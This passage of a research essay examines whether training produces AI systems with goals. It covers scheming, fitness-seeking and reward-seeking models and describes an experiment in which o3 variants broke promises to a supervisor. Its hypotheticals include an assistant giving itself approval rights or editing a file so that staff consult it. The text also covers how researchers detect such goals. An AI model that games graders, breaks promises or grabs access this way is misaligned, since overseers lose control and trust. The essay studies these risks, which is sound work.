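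Experiments on small networks have tested whether varied training produces a general method. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on mixtures of tasks. In their simplest set-up, each task is an urn with its own proportions of different balls. The network sees a series of draws from one urn and predicts the next. It can do this by memorizing the training urns, inferring which one the draws probably came from, and using that urn's proportions. Or it can generalize by estimating the proportions from the draws, which also works for urns not seen in training.

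With few urns the networks memorized, and with many they generalized. In between, they generalized at first and went over to memorizing as training continued. Wurgaft and colleagues explain both patterns with one formula for the log-odds of memorizing, a quantity that is positive when memorizing is the more likely strategy:

γ · t^(1 − α) · ΔL − ΔK

Here t is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better memorizing predicts the training tasks, ΔK measures how much more complex memorizing is, and γ and α are constants. Extra urns lengthen the list that a memorizing network has to store, so ΔK goes up and the network generalizes. Further training raises the first term, and the network can then memorize despite the added complexity. With three fitted constants (the third is inside ΔK), the formula predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly.

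Wider networks also memorized more, so training may favor simple solutions less in very large models. But the amount of training before memorization took over grew faster than the number of tasks, and modern language models are trained on hugely varied data. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesizes a critical level of diversity above which a network never switches to memorizing. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), performance on new tasks worsens during training if there are few training tasks and steadily improves if there are many.

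The spread of the tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained networks on tasks that each correspond to a direction, with the directions drawn from a cap on a sphere. The networks found a solution that worked in every direction only when the cap extended about 120 degrees from its centre, covering well over half the sphere. By analogy, training that rewarded many similar ways of gaining influence might not prepare a system for a very different one.

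None of these networks had to search. The general method for the urns is to count the draws so far and make a small allowance for balls not yet drawn. This method doesn't compare actions or need a goal. Training on varied tasks can therefore produce a method that works on new tasks of the same form without producing a planner.

### A search that accepts any goal

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has argued that training will favour what he calls general-purpose search, a procedure that takes any goal from a wide class and returns a plan for achieving it. His main reason is that big planning problems break down into smaller ones. For example, one can plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle by finding a route to Sacramento and then a route from there to Seattle. A single procedure that accepts any start and any destination can plan every leg, and it takes up less room than a separate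 planner for each.

Such a search can also be fast. Someone planning a trip to the shops might first find a free hour and then pick a shop near where they will be at that time, rather than compare hundreds of complete plans. Ignoring most of the constraints at first is a general way to produce shortcuts. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the exit ignores the walls but is a rough guide to which passages to try first. These shortcuts depend much more on the surroundings than on the goal, so a planner can keep using them when its goal changes.

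But the more goals a search accepts, the less we can infer from its presence about what the system will pursue. In an AI assistant, the goal could come from the user's request and disappear when the task ends. It could also come from something like Barnett's switch statement, with one goal for coding and another for conversation. The assistant has a standing goal only if something in the network repeatedly supplies the same goal. Compression doesn't necessarily favor a fixed goal, because a rule that produces a suitable goal for each situation may take up no more room. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is enough to expect coherent objectives, though they assume it is.

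The office assistant's planner had no standing goal when it found that gaining approval rights was the quickest way to get a report approved. Planners may often arrive at intermediate steps like this, because money, access and time help with so many tasks. But without a standing goal, nothing drives a planner to keep searching once the task is done.

### Three ways to earn full marks

In December 2025 Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the behavioral selection model, a way to reason about which goals training will produce. The trash-grabbing circuit comes from this work. In this model, a chain of causes runs from a pattern of computation in the network, through actions and reward, to the influence that the pattern keeps once the system is in use. To predict what training favours, one estimates how strongly each candidate pattern would cause its own survival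 through this chain.

In a simple version of the model, where only reward affects survival, three kinds of candidate can do equally well. A fitness-seeker aims for reward, staying in use, or something else closely tied to its selection. A schemer, like the policy in Christiano's paperclip example, seeks a high score because staying in use would serve some further goal. A kludge is a patchwork of habits and context-specific motivations that together earn full reward.

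Suppose training includes a faulty test that a correct program would fail. After deployment, the system comes across the file that determines which AI model a company's staff consult.

| Candidate | Why it gets the program past the faulty test | When it would edit the file |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | It expects this to bring reward or keep it in use | When it expects the edit to do the same |
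| Schemer | It expects a high score to help with its further goal | When it expects the edit to help with that goal |
| Kludge | A failing test triggers a habit of making tests pass | When one of its habits or narrow motivations happens to apply |

All three get the same score on the test, so training on it does nothing to separate them.

Mallen still gives a reason to expect training on varied environments to favor a general tendency to seek reward over kludges. Suppose training moves to an environment where none of the system's habits fit, but the system can tell what would earn reward. If part of the network pushes towards whatever will score well, that part produces the rewarded action, and training strengthens it. The same thing happens in each new environment, while a habit suited to one environment is strengthened only there. Language models learn general patterns of language in a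 similar way, because those patterns help with many texts and a memorized passage helps with only one. The argument assumes that the system already has some tendency to seek a high score and knows how to get one. Otherwise, training can only strengthen whichever habit comes closest to the rewarded action.

Training may also lack variety in its rewards. Mallen notes that developers might use only a few reward functions, such as automatic tests for code and one fixed model that rates everything else. A system could then earn full reward with one motivation for each reward function, even if it trained on many thousands of tasks. This is the same problem as counting N, but for kinds of reward instead of kinds of situation.

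What a system learns also depends on what it tries. A model that gets caught the first few times it attempts a trick may never attempt it again, even if a subtler version would have earned more reward later. Mallen thinks that many current models finish reinforcement learning without ever trying tricks that would have earned reward, and so stay closer to what they learned from human text. Speed also favours kludges, since a habit needs no reasoning about reward. Simplicity counts against kludges, because a fitness-seeker or a schemer has one goal that covers every situation. There are also far more possible schemers than fitness-seekers, because almost any long-term goal would give a system a reason to score well. Mallen treats a candidate's score as important but not decisive evidence about what will emerge.

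### Seeking the grader's approval

Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research, January 2026) gives a reason to expect fitness-seekers rather than schemers. A schemer needs extra reasoning to check that a high score still serves its long-term goal. If a high score always serves that goal during training, the extra reasoning never changes what the system does and may disappear, leaving a system that just seeks a high score.

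One kind of fitness-seeker, the reward-seeker, wants high reward in the current episode, the stretch of activity that shares a single reward. Another, which Mallen calls an influence-seeker, wants to keep shaping the system's behaviour and will give up reward to do so. His term covers only systems that have influence as a goal, so it excludes goal-free influence-seeking. Developers could tell the two kinds apart by honestly offering a system high reward for harmful behaviour in a sealed-off setting. A reward-seeker that trusted the offer would accept it, while an influence-seeker would refuse, because developers might retrain it or decline to release it if it accepted. Mallen worries that developers who keep training away the misbehaviour they notice will end up selecting for influence-seekers or schemers.

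He doesn't count a rote trick, such as always hardcoding the answer to a faulty test, as fitness-seeking. He suspects that systems with only such tricks are less dangerous, partly because they rely more on familiar circumstances to act coherently. He doesn't argue for this at length, but it is close to the claim that a system needs a goal to exploit new opportunities.

Real systems will probably have mixed motivations. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026), Mallen writes that current models' misbehaviour is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. Pretraining may also affect whose reward a model seeks. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (March 2026), Anders and Mallen point out that human writing tends to refer to an AI model by a single name. A model might therefore start out seeking reward for every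 copy of itself, and reinforcement learning might not remove this tendency if the pressure against it is weak.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes will earn reward. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of a version on thousands of invented documents. One copy read that the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other read the reverse. The documents covered only what the grader and the leadership wanted, so the copies could not simply imitate an AI that acted on it. Each copy then faced a task that it could finish only with a certain tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

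Late in training, the copy that had read that the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, against 9% for the other copy. Earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. Like outcome devaluation in rats, the method changes what is known about an outcome and leaves the cues alone, so a pure habit should produce much the same behaviour in both copies. The large difference late in training is good evidence that the model represented what the grader rewarded and used this to choose its actions. Højmark and colleagues also describe Anthropic's finding that steering Claude Fable 5's internal activity against its representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

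The gap grew during training, which fits the prediction that kludges have less influence as training continues. But this result comes from a single training run, and the strength of the trend varied across the coding tests. Højmark and colleagues restrict their conclusions to the situations they tested, since a model might rely on habits in ordinary chat and reason about graders only when it writes code. Cheating also doesn't always involve reasoning about graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped.

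Unlike that habit, a goal of pleasing the grader can lead a model to use means that never came up in training. At the extreme, Højmark and colleagues suggest, a reward-seeker might try to seize control of the reward process itself. But *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, by members of the same team, raises the possibility that a model learns separately what graders check in each kind of task. The model would then have a patchwork of small goals instead of one unified goal, and these would give it little guidance in a setting with no obvious grader.

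The team thinks that current models probably seek approval for its own sake, but its results fit equally well with a model that seeks approval to achieve something later. To tell these apart, the team proposes changing what a model believes about whether graders have power over its long-term goals. A model that wants approval only as a means should stop trying to please graders who have no such power.

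## Is a goal inside the system or only in our description of it?

The version of o3 that broke its promises late in training must have represented what the grader would reward. Whether it also had a goal depends partly on what "goal" means, and people who write about AI use the word in at least three ways.

A standing goal is a representation that stays in the system across tasks and guides its choices in all of them, like the wish for paperclips in Christiano's example. A task goal lasts only as long as the task. It can come from an instruction or from the system's own reasoning, as when a planner turns "get this report approved" into "find out who approves reports". A goal description is a short summary that lets an observer predict what a system will do, whatever happens inside the system.

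*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay about two well-known accounts of how AI could seize control, shows how an assistant can have task goals without a standing goal. Suppose a user wants an assistant to make sure she is on time for a meeting next Thursday. The assistant picks a sensible hour and sets reminders, so it is planning for an outcome days away. On another occasion, it investigates a scientific question and plans for a different outcome. The assistant could do both without wanting any outcome common to the two tasks.

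The claim that a system needs a goal to exploit new openings depends on what counts as a goal. If only standing goals count, the claim is probably too strong, because the office assistant that gave itself approval rights needed only a planner and an ordinary request. If task goals also count, the claim means that some represented outcome must guide the system while it exploits the opening. That could be false, and the assistant that simply repeated whatever brought more replies would be a modest counterexample.

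If a goal description is enough for a system to have a goal, the claim is nearly true by definition. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* describes a hypothetical rat that has learned to take three steps to a lever and press it when a note sounds. If the rat is then placed six steps away, an observer who expects it to walk all six steps and press the lever, rather than stop after three and press at nothing, is already treating it as having a goal. The description is justified by the rat's success in changed conditions. Similarly, if a system dependably exploited many new kinds of opening, "it seeks influence" would be the easiest way to predict its behavior, so by this standard it would automatically have the goal. But the claim would then reassure nobody, because we could establish that a system lacked the goal only by watching it pass up the openings.

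### Dennett's stance and the patterns it finds

The idea of a goal as a description comes mostly from Dennett. He called the strategy of predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires the "intentional stance". If you throw a brick at someone, you can easily predict that they will duck. Trying to predict this by tracing the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from nerve to muscle would be hopeless.

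In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asked whether the beliefs and desires in such predictions are real. He began with a picture of 900 dots, in rows where ten black dots alternate with ten white ones. Someone could transmit the picture by listing every dot, or much more briefly by stating the rule. If a few dots don't fit the rule, the rule plus a list of exceptions is still shorter than the full list. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found it.

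He then turned to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, someone could build a general-purpose computer inside the grid and run a chess program on it. An observer could then predict what the grid does next by calculating the states of trillions of cells, or by asking what a good chess player would do. The second method is sometimes wrong, because the program may play badly, but it takes far less calculation.

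Describing a system by a goal simplifies the observer's account of it, but that doesn't imply that training has compressed anything inside the system. Dennett says that a rule preserved by selection need not be represented anywhere, just as a bird's wing follows the principles of aerodynamics without containing them. The description "it is trying to reach a cow" fits the liver fluke quite well, but the fluke is still goal-free in the sense that no representation of a cow guides it. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) likewise treats talk of goals as a perspective an observer may take, rather than an inherent property of the system.

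Two descriptions can also predict behavior equally well. Dennett imagines two observers with different accounts of a woman's beliefs and desires. Both predict her actions reliably over the long run and treat their occasional wrong predictions as noise, but they sometimes disagree, even about a momentous decision. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which account gives her real beliefs.

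This is a problem if we care about novel opportunities. "It tries to be useful" and "it tries to be consulted" could predict an office assistant's behaviour equally well for years, then lead to different predictions about whether it will edit the file that drops a rival. Dennett accepts that someone who went into enough physical detail could have predicted the woman's decision, and the same should hold for the assistant. When two descriptions fit past behaviour equally well, we can separate them only by testing the new situation or by looking inside the system.

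### Scoring agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They compare two kinds of explanation for a series of moves. A "device" explanation says how the system reacts to each input, while an "agent" explanation says what the system is trying to achieve. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, then

P(agent | moves) = A / (A + D)

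where A is the probability that the agent explanations together give to the observed moves, and D is the same for the device explanations.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices react only to the last move and the contents of the cell directly ahead, which makes 24 possible cues. Their agents head for one of the four balloons and sometimes make mistakes. The table shows −ln of the probability of the triangle's moves under each kind of explanation, so a lower number means a better fit.

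| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The gap of 6.85 for the direct route to the magenta balloon means that the agent explanations made the moves about 940 times as probable. The long detour to the blue balloon still counts as the work of an agent, because few simple reactions would reach it at all.

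But a high score is not evidence of planning. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without the search it is normally paired with. The network just reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. The score also depends on which explanations are compared. Describing the system as a device that sees across the grid and turns towards anything magenta might explain the direct route as well as describing it as an agent.

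MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a verdict. They ask how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. To avoid assuming perfect competence, they consider every level of success the system might have and, for each level, the most random policy that achieves it. For a single choice among n actions, the score is

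max over β of E[ln pβ(a | s)] + ln n, where pβ(a | s) ∝ exp(β · U(a, s))

Here U(a, s) is how well action a is expected to serve the goal in situation s, and pβ(a | s) is the predicted probability of that action. E is the average over what the system actually does. β sets how strongly the predicted actions favour the goal. When β is zero they are random, and as β grows they approach the best possible actions.

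Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best β predicts this rate, so the average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Adding ln 2, about 0.69, gives a score of 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative and the measure ignores the direction of the effect.

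When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small simulated world, the best policies' goal-directedness scores for reaching it fell, because many other policies also did well. The same policies still scored high for the narrower goal of reaching the nearest squares. The researchers also prove that if a system's actions affect its final aim only through an intermediate step, it will score at least as high for that step as for the aim. An assistant that could reach its aim only by gaining influence would therefore score at least as high for influence as for the aim. This helps a developer who doesn't know the final aim, although the score cannot show whether the assistant wants influence for its own sake.

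The score depends on the situations in which it is measured. The complete tic-tac-toe table and the minimax player make the same moves under the normal rules, so they get the same score there. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that interventions might distinguish goals that still predict behaviour after a distribution shift from goals that only fit the original situations.

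Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, define an agent as a system that adapts when its actions begin to affect the world differently. On this definition, a training process can be an agent, but the policy it produces usually isn't, because it no longer changes once training ends. A policy that learned to adapt within a task might be an exception.

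### Is there a slot for the goal?

In *Scheming AIs*, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness. A cleanly goal-directed system has what he calls a goal slot, and an engine of knowledge and reasoning that serves whatever goal is in the slot. If training changes the goal, the engine serves the new one. A messy system appears to pursue a goal because of a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations activate, and it is hard to separate its goals from its abilities.

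Humans are somewhere in between. We can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but someone may not want a cookie until they walk past the jar and start reaching into it. Carlsmith also describes a bond trader whose rules of thumb work better than explicit reasoning in the bond market but would fail in cryptocurrency. He expects AI systems at roughly human level to stay somewhat messy, and points out that humans seek power despite being messy.

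He suspects that a schemer would need cleaner goals than an ordinary helpful assistant. An assistant can earn much of its reward through good local habits, but a schemer has to behave well because it calculates that doing so will benefit it, and be able to stop when that calculation changes. Christiano's influence-seekers do this when they stop cooperating. A system made mostly of habits might keep cooperating even after defection became the better strategy.

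In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) doubt that there is a true goal beneath a system's habits. They mainly argue against the claim that training will probably produce a schemer because possible schemers far outnumber possible well-behaved systems. They reply that similar counting would predict that networks memorize their training data and fail on anything new, which they usually don't. A defender might still say that because goals explain behaviour, counting goals is legitimate even where counting behaviours is not. Belrose and Pope call the view behind this reply goal realism. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that a system learns many heuristics suited to particular contexts, which people may or may not find it convenient to summarize as a goal. Belrose later explained that the attack on goal realism was "an argument in the alternative",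 needed only if the objection to counting fails.

One of their reasons is that a network able to pursue any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal and give up the advantages of specialising.

Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit inner objective may be a poor guide to what a system will do. In their example, a hospital uses a language model to propose many plans for an operation. A classifier, trained on past cases, estimates how likely each plan is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They expect such a system to find plans that fool the classifier, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery, however many plans it considers.

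The hospital example is a good warning against inferring a system's aims from its internal scores. It is less convincing as a model of planning in general, because the classifier scores plans by their resemblance to past safe plans and does not predict their results. A planner with a good world model would compare predicted results, so more search might lead it to effective plans as well as deceptive-looking ones. Belrose and Pope think more sophisticated designs would have the same basic problem, since these would also select for whatever an internal classifier scores highly.

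Critics of the view that systems have no inner goals make several arguments. Training a network as a whole doesn't rule out a separable goal, because evolution also shapes organisms as wholes, but they have fairly separate organs. Critics also argue that a person can buy a ticket to New York because she wants to be there and sees that the flight will take her, in which case her representation of being in New York is part of the explanation. Finally, they argue that someone who wants to reduce goals to something simpler could reduce them to mechanisms in the system instead of patterns in behaviour.

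Belrose and Pope anticipate that last objection. They argue that a goal cannot change without a change in behaviour in some possible scenario, and take this as a sign that behaviour is more basic. But the possible scenarios include openings that nobody has tested. Two networks could behave identically throughout training and differ only when they encounter the decisive settings file, and something inside them would have to cause that difference. Belrose and Pope list as an open question which learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations, and calling those patterns heuristics instead of goals doesn't answer it.

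### When a habit calls a planner

Carlsmith's cookie jar has a counterpart in systems that can plan. Suppose training has given the office assistant a habit of setting its planner the target "keep this user" whenever a user seems about to leave. The cue is familiar from training, but the planner can find a means that never came up there, such as offering to take over the user's calendar.

As with Barnett's subroutines, the assistant has a goal while the planner is running, but it has no standing goal, because the target disappears once the user has stayed or left. "It tries to keep users" would describe many such episodes very well, but an observer could not tell from them whether the target is always there or whether the habit creates it each time.

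Testing an opportunity that lacks the cue would help tell these apart. For example, the assistant might come across the file that determines which AI model the staff consult. Editing it would keep a great many users, but if nobody is about to leave at the time, the habit isn't triggered and the planner never receives the target. An assistant with a standing goal of being consulted might see the file's value at once. In the mixed system, the planner can find new ways to keep users, but only when the cue triggers the habit. This restricts the system little if the cue is broad, since a habit of calling the planner whenever a task gets stuck would apply almost everywhere.

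Influence could also build up across many calls. Suppose the planner obtains a new permission for each of a hundred tasks, and the assistant never gives them back because it has a habit of leaving working settings alone. The task goals explain why it acquired each permission, but no goal explains why it now holds a hundred, and nothing in the assistant has to represent the total. Neither "goal-free" nor "power-seeking" alone fully describes this assistant.

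### Looking for goals in networks

If behaviour can't settle which kind of goal a system has, the next step is to look at its internals. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) gives a strict test of whether an observer can consistently interpret a system's internal states as beliefs that it updates correctly, and its actions as the best ones for a given goal in light of those beliefs. This test connects the goal description to the system's internals, but it assumes complete knowledge of how the system works, which nobody has for a large language model.

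Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no method can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their most serious objection is that the same behaviour fits goals described at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and may not care whether it eats now or later. These goals would all lead it to the cheese, but to different behaviour if the cheese were swapped for something else. They also point out that MacDermott and colleagues' measure models a single agent, whose success does not depend on what other agents decide. When two mice race for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on how the other decides, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. Gaining influence usually involves this kind of dependence on other agents.

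Looking for a goal inside the system is also difficult, because different networks can pursue the same goal through different machinery, and the full content of a goal may not be inside the system at all. A mouse could search successfully for cheese while representing only something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research on mice whose brains tracked progress through a task, and argue that the animals did not need an explicit representation of the goal to reach it. A search for the goal itself might miss this progress tracking. But tracking progress through a familiar sequence may not help a system much with an opportunity where that sequence doesn't apply.

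To test whether a network's goal can be read from its internals, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to identify from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither a linear probe nor a more flexible one did better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, which seems too strong a conclusion from this experiment. A network that sorts points into two groups doesn't choose actions for their results, so it has no goal to find beyond the task that shaped it. The failure to read the task from raw weights is also weak evidence about what a probe could read from a network's activity while it runs. In 2024, Xu and Rivera used the activity of networks trained with frequent or infrequent feedback to estimate how goal-directed those networks were.

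Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a behavioural method that Everitt and others proposed for language models in 2025. It measures a model's abilities in controlled settings, estimates how well the model would perform a task if it used those abilities fully, and compares that estimate with the model's actual performance. The method can separate a lack of ability from a lack of effort, which the mouse's score of 0.19 cannot do. But it measures how hard a model pursues a task that somebody has set, so it would not reveal whether the model also has a standing goal.

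The belief-changing experiment by Højmark and colleagues avoids some of these problems because it doesn't need a complete account of the network. But the experimenter must first guess which outcome the model pursues. MacDermott and colleagues' score requires the same guess, and they warn that it can be misleadingly low for a system that strongly pursues something nobody thought to measure.

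## What do selection theorems prove about the insides of capable agents?

A selection theorem is a proof that systems which perform well across a class of tasks must have a certain internal structure. Such proofs let researchers draw conclusions about capable systems in general, without searching each network for a goal. *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) named these results and proposed a programme for finding more. Training, natural selection and markets all tend to keep whatever performs well, so a proof about good performance is also a prediction about what these processes will produce.

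Wentworth wants to learn an agent's "type signature", meaning what parts it has, what passes between them, and how they correspond to the underlying physical system. He suggests looking for a theorem that would explain why organisms that stay in one place don't usually develop brains. His open questions include whether an agent has a goal at all, what could represent the goal, and whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like internal design. If it did, a system that reliably exploited new opportunities would probably have to contain a goal. But so far the strongest proofs concern world models.

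### A regulator that does nothing

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, tried to prove that anything which controls a system well must be a model of it. One of their examples is an airport. Events in the system, such as the positions of aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks, combine with the control tower's responses to produce an outcome. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy,

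H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy measures how varied the outcomes are, and it is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same situation in different ways, which lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability towards the more common outcome would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator was not optimal. All its responses to one situation must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the simplest optimal regulator uses only one of them. Its response then depends only on the situation, and Conant and Ashby count any such dependence as a model. They concluded that a brain, so far as it succeeds as a regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

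But a response that never changes also passes this test. Imagine a control tower that closes the airport every day. No aircraft ever land, so the outcome has zero entropy, and by Conant and Ashby's definition the tower is an optimal regulator, whether or not that outcome is good. The tower also counts as a model of the air traffic, although it takes in no information about aircraft, because its response to each situation is fixed and their definition of a model allows the same response to every situation.

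*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) reports that the theorem's original paper had over 1,700 citations and that people still debate whether it proves the claim in its title. There is also practical evidence against a broad reading of the theorem. *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers in artificial life, who build simple lifelike systems, have produced many that perform tasks apparently without a model.

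Wentworth proposed a repair in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), which adds four conditions. The regulator makes the best possible decisions, it receives information in two stages, it keeps as little information as it can between the stages, and the second stage can present it with many different decision problems. Wentworth proves that what such a regulator keeps must be equivalent to the full set of probabilities for the state of the system, given the first-stage information. For example, someone might inspect a machine in the morning, write a note, and use only that note in the afternoon to accept or refuse a bet that the machine will break down. A note that reads "probably will" is enough if the bet is always at even odds, but the note has to record the probability if the odds could be anything.

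This is a model in the ordinary sense, and a constant response no longer qualifies. But the proof assumes an agent that decides perfectly and uses the smallest possible memory, and a trained network is unlikely to do either.

### Good decisions after the world changes

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) drops the condition on memory and requires robust performance instead. It models an environment as variables linked by cause and effect, and a distribution shift as an intervention on some of those variables, such as forcing one to a certain value. For each shift, the agent supplies the decision rule it would use. If all these rules are optimal, then in almost every such environment an observer can work out from the rules alone which of the variables that affect the agent's score cause which others, and with what probabilities.

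The proof uses the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an adviser recommends an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not, and the chance of rain is 30%. An observer who doesn't know this figure announces a shift: a machine will make it rain with probability q, and otherwise the weather will be left alone. The chance of rain becomes q + 0.3(1 − q), which passes one half when q is about 0.29. The observer can gradually raise q to find where the recommendation changes, then use that value to calculate the original 30%. An adviser that changed its recommendation at the right point must have contained that figure in some form.

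Few agents are optimal, so Richens and Everitt also allow some regret, the gap between a policy's performance and the best possible performance. The recovered model is then approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. They also prove the converse, that a good enough causal model lets an agent find low-regret decisions after any of these shifts.

The causal part matters for habits that rely on coincidences. Barnett's lunar lander flew into a red crater because the landing pad had always been red in training. A program that kept choosing the right spot however people repainted the ground could not rely on color like this. Its choices would have to distinguish what makes a spot a landing pad from features that merely occur alongside one.

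The theorem leaves out much of what makes an opportunity novel, though. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision has no effect on the environment, as when an adviser forecasts rain, but gaining influence does affect the environment. They also assume that the set of variables stays the same, so the theorem doesn't cover a delivery program that has variables only for vans and warehouses and then encounters loading bays. In the proof, "a large set of shifts" means every possible mixture of simple interventions. An agent that copes well with some changes and badly with others may have only part of the causal model, or none that an observer could recover in this way.

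### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent whose actions change its surroundings. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Pss′(a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. These probabilities never change. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other.

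The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Each goal is built from simple conditions, such as being in a certain state now, at the next step, or eventually. Conditions can form a sequence, and "or" can join several sequences into one goal. A goal's depth is the number of conditions in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ is a form of regret.

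Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is likely to go wrong, the robot should look for the engineer. A competent robot's choice depends on how likely each option is to work, so an observer can learn something about those probabilities from the choice.

The proof uses such either-or goals to work out what an agent's policy implies about a probability. Suppose a van that takes a certain bridge avoids traffic with probability p. We give the agent a goal with two branches. It meets the goal if it raises a green flag and then avoids traffic on at most k of ten trips over the bridge, or if it raises a red flag and then avoids traffic on more than k of them. The flag commits it to one branch, and it cannot affect the traffic, so it should raise the flag for the likelier branch. If p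 is 0.7, the chances are as follows.

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Red |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Green |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Green |

As k increases, a perfect agent switches from red to green at 7. Someone who saw only the flags could conclude that p is about 7/10. An imperfect agent has some leeway, but with a δ of 0.1 it must still switch at 7, because choosing green at 6 would give it only 54% of the best possible chance, and choosing red at 7 only 62%. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers a model of the whole environment.

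Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability. Each trial adds two conditions to the goal, one for taking the action and one for its result, and the flag adds one more. A depth of 11 therefore corresponds to five trials, and a depth of 101 to fifty. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. Poor performance over long tasks is evidence too. An agent with a δ of 0.9, which may manage only a tenth of the best possible success rate, gives the same limit of 0.07 if it can do so at depth 901.

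The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.01, the error at depth 101 with a δ of 0.1 can be as large as 0.015, which is more than P itself. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent need not learn such unlikely transitions. A decisive chance to gain influence might well depend on one of them, such as a rare safeguard failure.

The researchers tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The researchers then used a simplified version of the procedure to recover the probabilities from the agents' choices. At depth 100, the average error was 0.156 for agents with 500 steps and 0.032 for those with 10,000. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover any of the agents, but the recovered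 models were still fairly accurate on average.

However, the researchers had built an explicit world model into these agents, which estimated the probabilities from experience and then calculated what to do. The experiment is good evidence that an observer can recover a model from behaviour alone, even when the agent falls short of the theorem's assumptions. But it provides no evidence about whether a network trained by rewards would develop such a model.

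### When only the next step counts

In a second theorem in the same paper, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals concern only the state immediately after its first action can be perfect and still reveal nothing about how likely any particular transition is. To choose well, the agent needs to know which action is best for each set of target states, but not how good that action is. Any choices it makes would also be optimal in a world where all actions had the same effects, and in such a world the probability of a given transition could be anything from 0 to 1.

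The delivery firm that picked the offer with more vans and warehouses is close to this case, because it looked only at the next day's holdings. It can be right every day without any information about what those holdings will lead to. So if training rewards nothing beyond the next step, the theorems give no reason to expect a world model. A language model may still have one from learning to predict human text.

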